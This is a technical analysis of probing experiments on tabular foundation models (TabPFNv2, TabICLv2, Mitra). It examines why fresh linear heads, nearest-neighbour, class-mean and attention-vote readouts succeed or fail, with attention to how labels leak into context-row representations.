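**TabPFNv2.** Accuracy rises by 31 pp between layers 8 and 9, and Biloš and colleagues take this as the point where the class structure becomes readable. Most of the earlier layers are well below 0.499, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, though the paper describes them as near chance. At layer 2, the probe is 21 pp below that baseline.

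Overfitting could explain part of this, since a head that guesses classes at random in the right proportions also scores below the majority baseline. But it can't easily explain the probe's score of 0.394 before the first block. The study measured an effective rank of zero at that point, so all the vectors in the sample were identical. Feature cells would differ from row to row, but the label cells of query rows all hold the same dummy value until the first attention step. If the probe used the label cells, it must have given every query row in a table the same answer.

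A head trained on identical vectors could learn only the class frequencies, so it would always predict the most common class. The probe did 10 percentage points worse than that. The likely reason is that the context rows' label cells contain their true labels, so the head learned to read a label that query rows don't have. In a related experiment, Biloš and colleagues name the "target column" (the label column) as the source of TabPFNv2's vectors. They don't name the source for the main fresh-head experiment, but the label cell now seems more likely.

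The depth profile must come from query rows, because a probe of the label cells before the first block would have been almost perfect on held-out context rows. The low scores before layer 9 are therefore poor evidence that TabPFNv2's early vectors lack class information. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found good predictions in the early layers of tabular models using decoders trained on synthetic tables from TabICL's open-source generator instead of on the context rows of each test table.

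On the full benchmark, a linear probe is 5.6 pp less accurate than the native model after layer 10 and 25.2 pp less accurate after the next block, which is the last. Most of the gap therefore appears in that one block, even though the native head predicts accurately from the same block's output.

One possible reason is that pretraining does not directly constrain the final vectors of context rows. The loss depends only on the predictions for query rows, and no attention step uses the context rows after the last block. Their layer 10 vectors still affect the predictions, because the last block attends to them, but their layer 11 vectors do not, and the fresh head trains on these layer 11 vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of TabICLv2, where the fresh head works.

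With retrained heads, Mitra's accuracy rises gradually from 0.576 to 0.777 at layer 9, although Biloš and colleagues say it follows a late-jump profile similar to TabPFNv2's. Mitra does resemble TabPFNv2 at the end, where accuracy falls to 0.676 at layer 12, compared with a native accuracy of 0.827 on these 45 datasets. The second released version also peaks at layer 9 (0.784) and ends at 0.673.

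These probes used the average of each row's feature-cell vectors and left out its label slot. If Mitra's native head takes the label slot as input, as its design suggests, the final drop of about 15 pp was measured on vectors that the native head never receives. Mitra's gap of 8.3 pp on the full benchmark was measured at layer 9, not the last layer, so it doesn't show how well a new linear head could replace Mitra's own.

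Mitra's native averages are also inconsistent. Its accuracy averages 0.860 on 49 datasets and 0.827 on 45 of them, so the other four would have to average 1.23, which is impossible. The two analyses must have used different settings. They may have differed in the number of context rows, since another Mitra experiment in the study used only 300. Whatever the cause, the size of Mitra's gap is less certain than that of the other two.

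A linear probe on TabICLv2 reaches 0.812 at the input to the main stack and 0.859 after the last block. The nearest-neighbour rule improves by only 3.2 percentage points between the first block and the last. Biloš and colleagues conclude that most of the class structure exists before the main stack runs, and that the stack's 26 million parameters add little accuracy.

Other studies also found that predictions can be read from early layers in this model family. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) found that TabICL can stop at an early layer and still predict well, while several middle layers of TabPFNv2 appear essential. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that TabICL's compression of each row produces a richer embedding of the raw data.

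But the main stack contributes more than "marginal" suggests. XGBoost, an ordinary classifier trained on the raw columns, scores 0.828, slightly better than the linear probe at the stack's input. A linear head gains 4.7 pp between the stack's input and its output, which puts it ahead of XGBoost. The study's summary table also lists the peak of TabICLv2's probe at layers 2 to 4. This contradicts the detailed results, in which the neighbour rule does best at layer 10 or 11 on 27 of the 49 datasets.

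The newer TabPFN-3 looks more like TabICLv2 in this respect. In *When Does Depth Help?*, readouts fitted separately to each layer of TabPFN-3 score 82.2% at layer 2 and 85.6% at the last of its 24 layers, averaged over 72 datasets. Like TabICLv2, TabPFN-3 condenses each row into one 512-entry vector before its main stack. This suggests that readability at every depth is associated with row compression rather than with one developer's models. The comparison is loose, though, because TabPFN-3 also has twice as many blocks in its main stack and a different native decoder.

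### Does TabPFNv2 lack a linear readout?

Biloš and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the representations, because TabICLv2's final vectors cluster by class and TabPFNv2's do not. They conclude more broadly that each network and its readout are "jointly designed", because rules that work on one model fail badly on the other. They limit this claim in an appendix, where they note that a newly fitted head recovers TabICLv2's accuracy, so the non-portability is asymmetric.

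Their tests of the weight penalty partly support them. They refitted TabPFNv2's probes on 45 datasets with penalties that differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and accuracy at the last layer stayed between 0.609 and 0.623. Since logistic regression also has no poor local minima, neither the penalty nor the optimiser is a likely cause of the linear head's failure.

The number and kind of training rows can also make a refitted head miss a much better linear readout, as another experiment in the same study shows. Biloš and colleagues disabled the last column-processing block of TabICLv2 and compared two linear probes on the damaged model's final vectors. An unchanged probe from the intact model scored 0.704, while a new probe scored 0.602 even though it was fitted to the damaged model's own context rows.

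They take the 0.602 to mean that the late representation no longer organises the classes linearly, even for a refitted probe. But the old probe is also linear and is 10 pp more accurate on the same vectors, so a linear readout with an accuracy of at least 0.704 existed, and refitting did not find it. The linear head's 0.582 on TabPFNv2 could be low for the same kind of reason. Whether a linear head could match TabPFNv2's native accuracy from layer 11 remains unknown.

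### The same architecture on regression

If linear readability were simply a property of TabICLv2's architecture, a linear probe should also work on the version of the model that predicts numbers instead of classes. It fails there. Biloš and colleagues measure this on ten regression datasets with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for row $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. TabICLv2 scores 0.805 with its own head. A linear probe on the final vectors scores −0.469, so its squared error is 1.47 times that of simply predicting the average, and about 7.5 times the native head's.

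The probe does poorly at every depth. Its score stays between −0.014 and 0.061 from the input of the main stack to layer 8, then drops to −0.157 at layer 9 and −0.463 at layer 10. In classification, linear accuracy rises through the same stack.

Biloš and colleagues conclude that the regression readout is non-linear. It may be, but non-linearity alone would not explain a negative $R^2$. If the target had no linear relation to the vectors, a well-regularised probe would give them almost no weight and score about zero. A score of −0.469 means the probe fitted a relation that did not hold on the rows used for scoring.

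The probe's score could have collapsed because it had too few training rows. They describe the probe as a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) on the vectors of the query rows. The ten datasets have between 517 and 1,538 rows, so an 80/20 split leaves only about 100 to 310 query rows. Each vector has 512 entries, so the probe would have more weights than training examples. The vectors also spread over more directions with depth, from an effective rank of 19 at the start of the main stack to 100 at the end, which makes it easier for a linear probe to overfit at the depths where its score collapses.

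The same final vectors still contain the information, since a nearest-neighbour rule on them reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.58. The shape of the native head cannot explain the contrast with classification either. Biloš and colleagues attribute the unusual importance of the regression model's last block to its head being "a full MLP rather than a linear projection", but Qu and colleagues report a two-layer MLP for TabICLv2's classifier too.

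This comparison is less controlled than the one between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, because the regression model has its own weights and its probe was apparently trained on different rows than the classification heads. The result still rules out the general claim that TabICLv2's representations are linearly readable. Whether a retrained head succeeds depends on the task as well as the architecture.

### What the experiments varied

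The main comparison used one hidden-layer width for each model. An appendix reports tests of heads ranging from a linear one to an MLP with four hidden layers, as well as a support vector machine, another non-linear classifier. These tests covered only TabPFNv2, on ten datasets with one seed.

| Head on TabPFNv2's final vectors | Hidden units | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 0.719 |
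| One hidden layer | 64 | 0.695 |
| Two hidden layers | 128, 64 | 0.591 |
| Three hidden layers | 256, 128, 64 | 0.601 |
| Four hidden layers | 512, 256, 128, 64 | 0.587 |
| Support vector machine | none | 0.406 |

From these results, Biloš and colleagues conclude that the final representation contains no class structure beyond what a linear head recovers. The native head, an MLP, is a counterexample if it takes the same vectors, because it scores 0.961 on mfeat-factors, where the best new head scored 0.757. They also suggest that the larger heads overfit because the class signal is "already linearly readable", which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that TabPFNv2 lacks a linear readout.

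The individual scores look more like the result of failed training or a mismatch between training and query rows than a lack of information in the representation. On blood-transfusion, where 76% of the rows belong to one class, all six heads scored either 0.760 or 0.240, which are the scores for predicting the common class for every row or the rare class for every row. On iris, four of the five neural heads, counting the linear one, scored exactly 0.667, while the MLP with three hidden layers reached 0.967. With one seed per dataset, scores like these can easily change how the heads rank on average.

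None of these heads had the native head's shape, a single hidden layer of 768 units. The experiment did not include TabICLv2, so it cannot show whether larger heads also become unreliable on vectors from which a linear head predicts well.

Biloš and colleagues did not vary the number of training rows for the fresh heads. They compared contexts of about 1,000 and 1,500 rows on six datasets, but only for readouts that need no fitting. A learning curve would help separate two explanations for the gap. If the head's accuracy on TabPFNv2 rose steadily with more rows, a shortage of examples would explain the gap well, but if it stayed flat, a difference between context and query vectors would be more likely. The benchmark's tables are not too small for neural classifiers in general, because an MLP they trained on the raw columns averaged 0.850 on 24 of the datasets, compared with 0.882 for TabPFNv2.

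They also promise a random-weight control wherever they report a probe's accuracy, but give none for the fresh heads, so it is unclear how much of TabICLv2's 0.859 comes from pretraining. XGBoost's 0.828 is only a partial substitute, because it is a different classifier on a different input. For TabPFNv2, the control would show whether a new head does worse on the trained vectors than on vectors from a random-weight model.

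All the fresh heads learned from the true labels, and Biloš and colleagues do not report how often the heads agreed with the model row by row. A head trained on the model's own class probabilities would be a more direct test of whether the vectors carry its decision. It would also get more information from each row, because its target would be a probability for every class instead of a single label, and it would learn to reproduce the model's mistakes. But the model has already received the label of each context row, so one would first have to hide that label and make the row a query.

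## Changing which rows and tokens the head is trained on

Biloš and colleagues trained their heads on context rows but scored them on query rows. The difference between these rows is the main alternative to the explanation that TabPFNv2's final representation has no good linear readout. One can test this alternative by keeping the model and the type of head the same and training the head on different rows.

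### Labels and placeholders

The difference is easiest to see at the input. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, present a small model for molecular data that uses a compact reimplementation of TabPFNv2's architecture. They also describe how the model encodes labels, which they say follows TabPFNv2. Every row's label cell starts from two numbers, a class index $c$ and a flag $t$. A context row has its own class index and $t=0$. A query row has the average class index of the context rows, $\bar c$, and $t=1$. A linear layer with learned vectors $u$, $v$ and $r$ turns the two numbers into the cell's first vector:

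$$e=c\,u+t\,v+r$$

The flag is necessary because the average can equal a real class index. If three equally common classes have indices 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1, and without the flag every query row would look like a labelled example of class 1.

All query rows in a table therefore start with the same vector, $\bar c\,u+v+r$. Suppose we train a linear head on the context rows' vectors at this point. Those vectors differ only along $u$, so a head with a penalty on large weights uses only that direction. To this head, every query row has an effective class index of

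$$\bar c+\frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}$$

and it gives every query row in the table the same class. With two classes, the first term leans towards the more common one. With more classes, it can point to a rare one. If classes 0, 1 and 2 make up 50%, 10% and 40% of the rows, for example, the average index is 0.9, which is closest to the class with 10%. The second term comes from the flag. It is the same for every table, and it can push the answer to the wrong class.

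In the following blocks, attention brings information from other rows into the label cells, and the query vectors begin to hold a prediction. But each step adds its output to the existing vector and normalises the sum, so a context row's own label can persist through the network unless a later step removes it.

### A toy case

A numerical version of the earlier copied-label example needs only two coordinates. The first holds the row's own label, 1 for class A and −1 for class B, but is 0.3 in query rows. The second holds a weaker signal that the model computes from the other rows.

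| Row | Vector | Score, $x_1+0.2x_2$ | Head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, class A | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | A |
| Context, class B | (−1, −0.2) | −1.04 | B |
| Query, class A | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.34 | A |
| Query, class B | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.26 | A |

The score comes from the maximum-margin head, the linear head whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training vectors. This head answers A for every query row. If 30% of the query rows belong to class A, its accuracy is 30%, compared with 70% for always answering B.

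Yet a linear head that used only the second coordinate would classify every query row and context row correctly. The context rows are no basis for preferring that head, because the head in the table also classifies all of them correctly, and with a larger margin (1.02 rather than 0.2).

More generally, let the context vectors be $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, and the query vectors $(m,b)$ and $(m,-b)$. The maximum-margin head gives the query rows scores of $am+b^2$ and $am-b^2$, so it gets both classes right only if

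$$|m|<\frac{b^2}{a}$$

In the toy case the limit is 0.04, and the placeholder's value of 0.3 is more than seven times that. With $m=-0.3$ the head would answer B every time and score 70%. So the sign of the offset determines whether a failed head matches the majority rate or falls below it.

A placeholder equal to the average label would give $m=0.3-0.7=-0.4$ here, which yields the majority answer. With two classes, accuracy can fall below the majority rate only if something else, possibly the query flag, shifts the query vectors.

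The failed head still gives the A queries higher scores than the B queries. If its constant were lower by 0.3, it would make no errors. Its AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the rows, would therefore be a perfect 1, even though its accuracy is 0.3. Computing AUROC for the fresh heads on TabPFNv2's two-class tables would be a quick first check for this kind of failure.

### Probes that do worse than guessing

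The linear probes on TabPFNv2's early layers look like a real case of this problem. Most of them score below the majority rate of 0.499, which overfitting alone could cause if the probes guessed each class about as often as it occurs.

But if class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the rows, guessing in proportion is right with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$, which is at least $1/C$ for $C$ classes. Of the 49 datasets, 25 have two classes and eight have ten, and the average of $1/C$ across all 49 is 0.353. The probes after the first three blocks score 0.307, 0.320 and 0.287. To score below 0.353, a probe must favour the rarer classes or be wrong in some other systematic way, as the head in the toy case is.

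The evidence for this is only suggestive. The average accuracy at layer 2 is about two standard errors below the limit, given a standard deviation of 0.210 across datasets and a standard error of 0.030. The link to the toy case is also an inference, and confirming it would require knowing which classes the probes predicted. If the explanation is right, an early probe should give nearly all the query rows in a table the same answer.

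The final-layer heads on blood-transfusion apparently predicted the same class for every row, since their scores matched the scores for doing so. Several heads scored exactly 0.667 on iris, which has three equally common classes. A head would get that score by classifying two of the classes perfectly and missing the third completely.

In the toy case, accuracy drops abruptly once the offset passes its limit, so accuracy should vary widely between tables. The standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across datasets is indeed larger at layer 11 (0.282) than at layer 10 (0.173). A large spread could also have other causes, such as a shortage of training rows on difficult tables.

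### Out-of-fold embeddings

A year before the fresh-head experiment, Ye and colleagues had already described the difference between the two kinds of row. Because one kind has true labels and the other has dummy labels, they called the resulting vectors "non-comparable" and proposed a leave-one-fold-out procedure to avoid the problem. Applied to the 800 context rows of credit-g with ten folds, it works like this:

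1. Split the 800 labelled rows into ten folds of 80.
2. Give the frozen model nine folds with their labels, and add the tenth fold as query rows with dummy labels.
3. Save the vectors of those 80 query rows.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds in the query position, until all 800 rows have a vector.
5. Train a logistic regression on the 800 vectors and the true labels.
6. Compute the vectors of the test rows with all 800 labelled rows as context, and score the head on them.

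López-García and colleagues explain the last step for their own model, which follows the same method. Each row's vector is computed without that row's label, so the head cannot learn to copy the label from the vector. The vectors still contain what the model inferred from the other rows, because 720 of those rows keep their labels.

The match isn't perfect because the training vectors come from ten slightly different contexts of 720 rows, while the test vectors come from one context of 800. More folds would reduce the difference but require more passes through the model, up to 800 if each row is held out alone.

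To test the vectors, Ye and colleagues compared TabPFNv2 with linear heads on 29 classification datasets. They trained their "vanilla" head on the label tokens of ordinary context rows, with the true labels in place. The heads in the later study were probably trained the same way. Ye and colleagues number the layers from 1, so their layer 12 is the final layer, which Biloš and colleagues call layer 11.

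| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Linear head, out-of-fold, up to three layers combined | 2.24 |
| Linear head, out-of-fold, layer 12 | 2.45 |
| TabPFNv2 with its native head | 3.12 |
| Linear head, vanilla | 3.43 |
| Linear head, out-of-fold, layer 9 | 4.72 |
| Linear head, out-of-fold, layer 6 | 5.03 |

The combined version uses layers chosen by their accuracy on a validation set and joins their vectors end to end. The six average ranks add up to 21, apart from rounding, which is the sum of 1 through 6, so each method is ranked only against the others in this table.

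A standard check for average ranks, the Nemenyi test, shows which differences are larger than chance would easily produce. For $k=6$ methods and $N=29$ datasets, two averages must differ by at least

$$2.850\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}\approx1.40$$

The top four methods are within 1.40 of each other, and the native head clearly outperforms layers 6 and 9. So Ye and colleagues are right to call the linear heads comparable to the model's own predictions, but the table does not show that the heads are better.

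Even so, the layer 12 result is hard to reconcile with the claim that TabPFNv2 has no linear readout. A linear head trained on query-style vectors from this final layer had a better average rank than the native head. If it had been about 25 pp less accurate on most datasets, it would almost always have ranked behind. The linear head has the advantage that it can adapt to each table, unlike the native head, but this would not help if the vectors had no linear structure.

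The vanilla result does not fit the row explanation well. That head also learned from context rows with their own labels, yet it ranked only slightly behind TabPFNv2. Its average rank of 3.43 means it came last on at most 14 of the 29 datasets. A head as weak as the one that lost to the native head on 39 of 42 datasets would probably have come last more often. Switching from vanilla to out-of-fold vectors improved the average rank by 0.98, as expected, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

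It is also a surprisingly good result for vectors that Ye and colleagues consider non-comparable. Ranks don't show how large the accuracy differences were, so this one number is weak evidence until someone repeats the comparison with accuracies.

Their experiments on large tables don't use the folds. They gave TabPFNv2 10,000 labelled rows as context and used the remaining training rows and the test rows as queries. They then trained a logistic regression on the remaining training rows, used it to classify the test rows, and combined the results of four such runs. In each run, the head's training and test vectors come from the same context, and both have dummy labels.

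On 18 large datasets, this was one of their two most successful extensions and clearly improved on TabPFNv2 alone. Part of the improvement may come from the additional labelled rows, which the model could not otherwise use.

Other groups have used the fold procedure but have not compared it with the vanilla version to test whether the choice of procedure explains failed heads. *TabFORGE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to extract vectors from the early and middle layers of a frozen TabPFN model, then builds a generator of synthetic tables on those vectors. López-García and colleagues use it to embed patient samples.

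### Placeholders for every row

Another way to make the rows match is to hide all the labels. Vogel, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) compared 13 ways of turning tables into vectors, including newer TabPFN and TabICL models, in *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings*. They fitted most of the in-context models to placeholder labels before extracting any vectors, so no row's vector contains its true label. They trained XGBoost on the row vectors after finding that it consistently did better than an MLP.

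The results were noticeably worse than the models' own predictions. Of the row vectors compared, only those from two older table encoders, TABBIE and TUTA, beat XGBoost trained directly on the columns, and only in binary classification. But in Biloš and colleagues' benchmark, a linear head on TabICLv2's vectors was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost when the context had true labels.

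The two studies used different datasets and heads, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a likely reason for the difference is that a model without true labels has no basis for inferring the target. Its vectors can describe a row's features but not a prediction learned from the other rows.

| Training vectors | Own label present? | True labels in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Yes | Yes |
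| Placeholders for all rows | No | No |
| Out-of-fold | No | Yes, from the other folds |

Out-of-fold vectors are the right ones for testing whether the final vectors carry the model's decision, because they exclude the row's own label but keep the information the model needs to make a decision.

### Why do TabICLv2's heads work?

TabICLv2's context rows also contain their own labels, yet fresh heads trained on them come close to the model's native accuracy. Therefore, including a label in the training rows is not enough to make a head fail.

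The toy case also shows that a strong class signal from the other rows makes the label copy harmless. If the second coordinate is 1 instead of 0.2, the context vectors become $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the query vectors become $(0.3,1)$ and $(0.3,-1)$. The limit for $m$ rises from 0.04 to 1, so the head classifies every query row correctly even though the context rows still contain the same copy of their labels.

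On this account, the row explanation for the asymmetry is that the label copy dominates TabPFNv2's final vectors and the shared class signal dominates TabICLv2's. This assumption is plausible but convenient, and we cannot tell from the accuracies alone whether it is true.

Running the same row through each model twice, once as a context row with its label and once as a query, could test the row explanation. The distance the row's vector moves between the two runs can then be compared with the distance between the average query vectors of different classes. If the movement is small relative to that distance in TabPFNv2 as well, the row explanation becomes much less plausible.

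A second objection is that linear probes work well at TabPFNv2's layers 9 and 10, even though they are trained on the same context rows with the same labels. If the row difference causes the failure at layer 11, that difference must be much smaller relative to the class signal one block earlier.

The last block could create such a difference, because pretraining does not directly constrain the vectors it outputs for context rows, although the same is true in TabICLv2, where it does no harm. If the last block does create this difference, a context vector might be a bad training example for a fresh head even if it contains no trace of its own label.

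Training heads on out-of-fold vectors at both layer 10 and layer 11 of TabPFNv2 would help explain the drop of about 20 pp between these layers. If the drop disappeared, the likely cause would be how the final block processes the context rows. If it remained, the query vectors themselves would have become harder to read with a linear head. Ye and colleagues' result for layer 12 suggests the drop would disappear, but they used other datasets and did not rank the two layers before it.

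### Which token did the heads use?

For TabPFNv2, the answer is probably the label cell, which is also the cell its native head reads. The main clue is that Biloš and colleagues measured an effective rank of zero before the first block. That fits the label cells of query rows, which are identical at that point, but not feature cells or an average over all of a row's cells, which would vary from row to row.

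This assumes they measured the rank and trained the probes on the same kind of cell. The probe's accuracy of 0.394 at that point supports this, because it lies between the average accuracy of picking one class per table at random (0.353) and that of always picking the most common class (0.499).

But they also describe TabPFNv2 as merging the label into the feature tokens, which would leave no separate label cell to extract. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the model in the same way.

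However, the reimplementation that López-García and colleagues use has a separate label token. A merged token does match the original TabPFN, which added each context row's label vector to a single vector for the row's features. The two accounts of a merged token may therefore be based on the older model.

Biloš and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which rows they scored the probes on. In the main text, they train on context rows and evaluate on query rows. In the appendix on probes, they split the context rows, using 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. In the appendix on fresh heads, they describe the first arrangement but say the protocol "matches" the second. For credit-g, the first arrangement means training on 800 context rows and scoring on 200 query rows, while the second means training on 640 of the context rows and scoring on the other 160.

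If the probes used TabPFNv2's label cells, their low score before the first block fits only the arrangement in the main text, because under the other arrangement the evaluation rows would contain their own labels. The same reasoning applies to TabICLv2. If its evaluation rows came from the context, its probe would probably score far above the reported 0.812 at the input to the main stack. The number of rows used for training is less certain.

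For Mitra, Biloš and colleagues averaged a row's feature cells and skipped its label slot. The row's own label can still reach those cells, but only through attention within the row, which mixes the label slot with the features. After the first block, the probe scores 0.576 on Mitra's first released version and 0.430 on the second, compared with 0.307 on TabPFNv2. This fits the idea that feature cells contain a weaker copy of the label, but the models differ in many other ways and the Mitra figures cover only 45 datasets.

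The late peaks in probe accuracy for Mitra and TabPFNv2 therefore come from different cells, so the two profiles are less comparable than they look. Mitra's feature cells can lose class information in the last blocks while its label cell gains it. A like-for-like comparison would use the label cell from both models and compute the training vectors out of fold. TabICLv2 needs only the out-of-fold vectors, because each row is already a single vector by the main stack.

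## Readouts that need no training: neighbours, class means and attention votes

A fresh head can fail because its training goes wrong. Some readouts avoid this problem because they have no weights to fit. They classify a query row by comparing it with the context rows using a fixed rule. Biloš and colleagues tested three such rules on the same frozen models: nearest neighbours, class means and an attention-weighted vote.

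These rules aren't trained, so a bad learning rate can't be the reason one fails on the final vectors. The study also reports how often each rule gives the same answer as the model, right or wrong, but doesn't report this for the fresh heads.

### The three rules

Let $h$ be the query row's vector and $h_i$ the vector of context row $i$, which has label $y_i$. The nearest-neighbour rule finds the set $N_k(h)$ of the $k$ context rows closest to $h$. Each class gets a probability equal to its share of those rows:

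$$\hat p(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(h)}\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$ is 1 if row $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise.

The class-mean rule, or prototype rule, averages the vectors of the $n_c$ context rows in each class and picks the class with the closest average:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\|^2$$

The squared distance from $h$ to the class mean $\mu_c$ expands to $\|h\|^2-2\mu_c\cdot h+\|\mu_c\|^2$. Since $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, the nearest-mean rule picks the class with the largest value of $2\mu_c\cdot h-\|\mu_c\|^2$. This makes it a linear head whose weights come from averaging instead of training. If it fails, another linear head could still succeed.

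Instead of distances, the vote uses the weights that an attention step gives the context rows, which add up to 1 for each query row. Transformers compute several sets of weights in parallel, one for each "attention head" (a different thing from the classification heads discussed so far). With $H$ attention heads, and $\alpha_i^{(j)}$ as the weight that attention head $j$ gives to row $i$, the vote is

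$$\hat p(c)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_i\alpha_i^{(j)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$$

For example, take four context rows and two attention heads:

| Context row | Label | Attention head 1 | Attention head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| 3 | B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 4 | B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The vote gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, so it picks A even though three of the four rows are in class B. With equal weights, B would win by 0.75 to 0.25. A nearest-neighbour rule with $k=3$ would also pick B, because any three of these rows include at least two from class B.

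Neighbours and votes are both weighted averages of the context labels. Statisticians have used such averages, known as Nadaraya-Watson regression, since 1964, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the method as a precursor of attention. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical method measures similarity by distance alone, while attention uses a learned weight matrix. Attention can therefore ignore directions unrelated to the label, including any that only separate context rows from query rows, whereas plain distance counts every direction equally.

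The vote has a precedent in language models. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, gave GPT-J labelled examples of positive and negative sentences and averaged the example labels using the attention weights of one head at a time. The best of these votes matched GPT-J's own predictions on 89.2% of the test sentences and the true labels on 86.4%. These are the best results from many heads, so they overstate how well a typical head does.

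### Swapping rules between models

These are the average accuracies on the full benchmark of 49 datasets:

| Model | Native head | Vote | Five neighbours | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The neighbour and class-mean readouts use the final vectors of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and the layer 9 vectors of Mitra. The attention vote uses layer 9 in TabPFNv2 and Mitra. For TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues use the block with the sharpest attention on each dataset.

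On TabICLv2, the class-mean rule is about 1.1 pp less accurate than the native head, so the model's final vectors have a good linear readout that needs no optimiser. Two earlier TabICL releases show the same pattern, with class-mean accuracies of 0.828 and 0.830 against a native accuracy of 0.852.

In TabICLv2's main stack, the accuracy of class means rises from 0.735 at the input to 0.854 at the output, whereas the neighbour rule gains only 3.2 pp between the first block and the last. The neighbour rule can succeed even if each class forms many small groups, but class means work best if each class surrounds a single centre. The stack apparently gathers each class's groups together, which would barely change the neighbour rule's accuracy.

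The vote on TabICLv2 does worse than always predicting the most common class (0.499). On mfeat-karhunen, which has ten equally common classes, it scores 0.043, less than half the accuracy of random guessing. Its attention must therefore favour rows from the wrong classes. In a separate measurement that adjusted for how similar the rows' features are, the study also found no dataset on which attention favoured rows of the same class, and 43 on which it significantly disfavoured them. Choosing the best block for each dataset raises the vote's accuracy to only 0.601.

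Biloš and colleagues base their "jointly designed" claim on these swaps. Mitra is weak evidence for it, since all three rules come within 9 pp of its native accuracy. The failed swaps on the other two models have different causes: TabICLv2's attention weights predict the labels poorly, while on TabPFNv2 the problem is the distances between vectors.

### Why distances fail on TabPFNv2

A retrained linear head scores 0.617 on TabPFNv2's final vectors over the same datasets, and both distance rules do even worse. The distance rules need no training, so a poor optimiser is unlikely to be the main reason that readouts of these vectors fail.

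The distance rules don't rule out the difference between context and query rows, though, because both rules measure distances between the two kinds of row. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) describes context and query rows as forming separate clusters in TabPFNv2, even when the underlying data have the same distribution.

The earlier toy case shows this effect on distances. Its context rows were $(1,0.2)$ for class A and $(-1,-0.2)$ for class B, and a query row from class B was $(0.3,-0.2)$. The squared distance from this query is 0.65 to the A row and 1.69 to the B row, so the nearest-neighbour and class-mean readouts both misclassify the query as A, as the trained head did.

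An odd result from the same study fits this explanation. Biloš and colleagues also chose the class-mean rule's layer separately for each dataset, based on held-out accuracy. Accuracy on TabPFNv2 fell from 0.523 to 0.305, though this selection should have helped or at least done little harm. The median choice was layer 0. They say that TabPFNv2's vectors "have not yet specialized" at that depth, but this doesn't explain why the selection procedure picked it.

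They may have selected the layer on held-out context rows. Early layers contain copies of the labels, so class means would classify these rows almost perfectly, and layer 0 would look best. The accuracy of 0.305 is also very close to the 0.307 a linear probe scores on query rows at layer 0. This is an inference, and it concerns the early layers more than the last one, but it is hard to see how else a search for the best layer could choose one with such low accuracy.

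Comparing query rows with other query rows avoids the mismatch. Rezaei Balef and colleagues do this in their layer-by-layer probes, including a nearest-neighbour probe. They split the query rows into a training part and an evaluation part, so no row in either part has its own label in its vector.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) passes every training row through TabICL's main stack a second time as a query, then replaces the model's MLP head with a weighted vote among the training rows. One version gives training row $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma\|q-k_i\|^2}$, where $q$ and $k_i$ are learned projections of the test row's and training row's vectors, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

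Their models perform on par with existing ones on 55 datasets. But they fine-tuned the network with the new readout in place, so this shows only that TabICL can learn to support such a rule, and its released vectors may not already do so. When a training row is passed as a query, its labelled copy stays in the context, where the query can attend to it. Out-of-fold vectors are computed without that copy, so a neighbour search among them would be a cleaner test of TabPFNv2.

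### What the vote takes as input

The attention vote reaches an accuracy of 0.804 on TabPFNv2 without using the final vector. It uses the attention weights at layer 9, which the model computes from the vectors entering that layer, and the context labels, which come directly from the table. Its accuracy shows that at layer 9 the model gives high weight to context rows with the right label. It is not direct evidence of what the query's vector contains two blocks later, so it does not show that a simple rule can read the final representation.

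Biloš and colleagues describe the swap as passing the final representation through each readout, but this isn't accurate for the vote. The 18.7 pp difference between the vote and the linear head on TabPFNv2 therefore comes from two readouts with different inputs.

The vote and the linear probe may still be indirectly connected. At layer 9, the attention step adds a weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$ to the query's label cell, where $v_i$ is a vector computed from context row $i$. If $v_i$ mainly encodes the row's label, the sum is an encoded version of the vote. This would explain why the linear probe jumps to 0.780 at the same layer, close to the vote's 0.804.

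The attention weights are sharpest at layer 9 on all 49 datasets. Their average entropy there is 1.756, compared with 3.126 at layer 0. If the unit is nats, this is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 6 context rows instead of 23.

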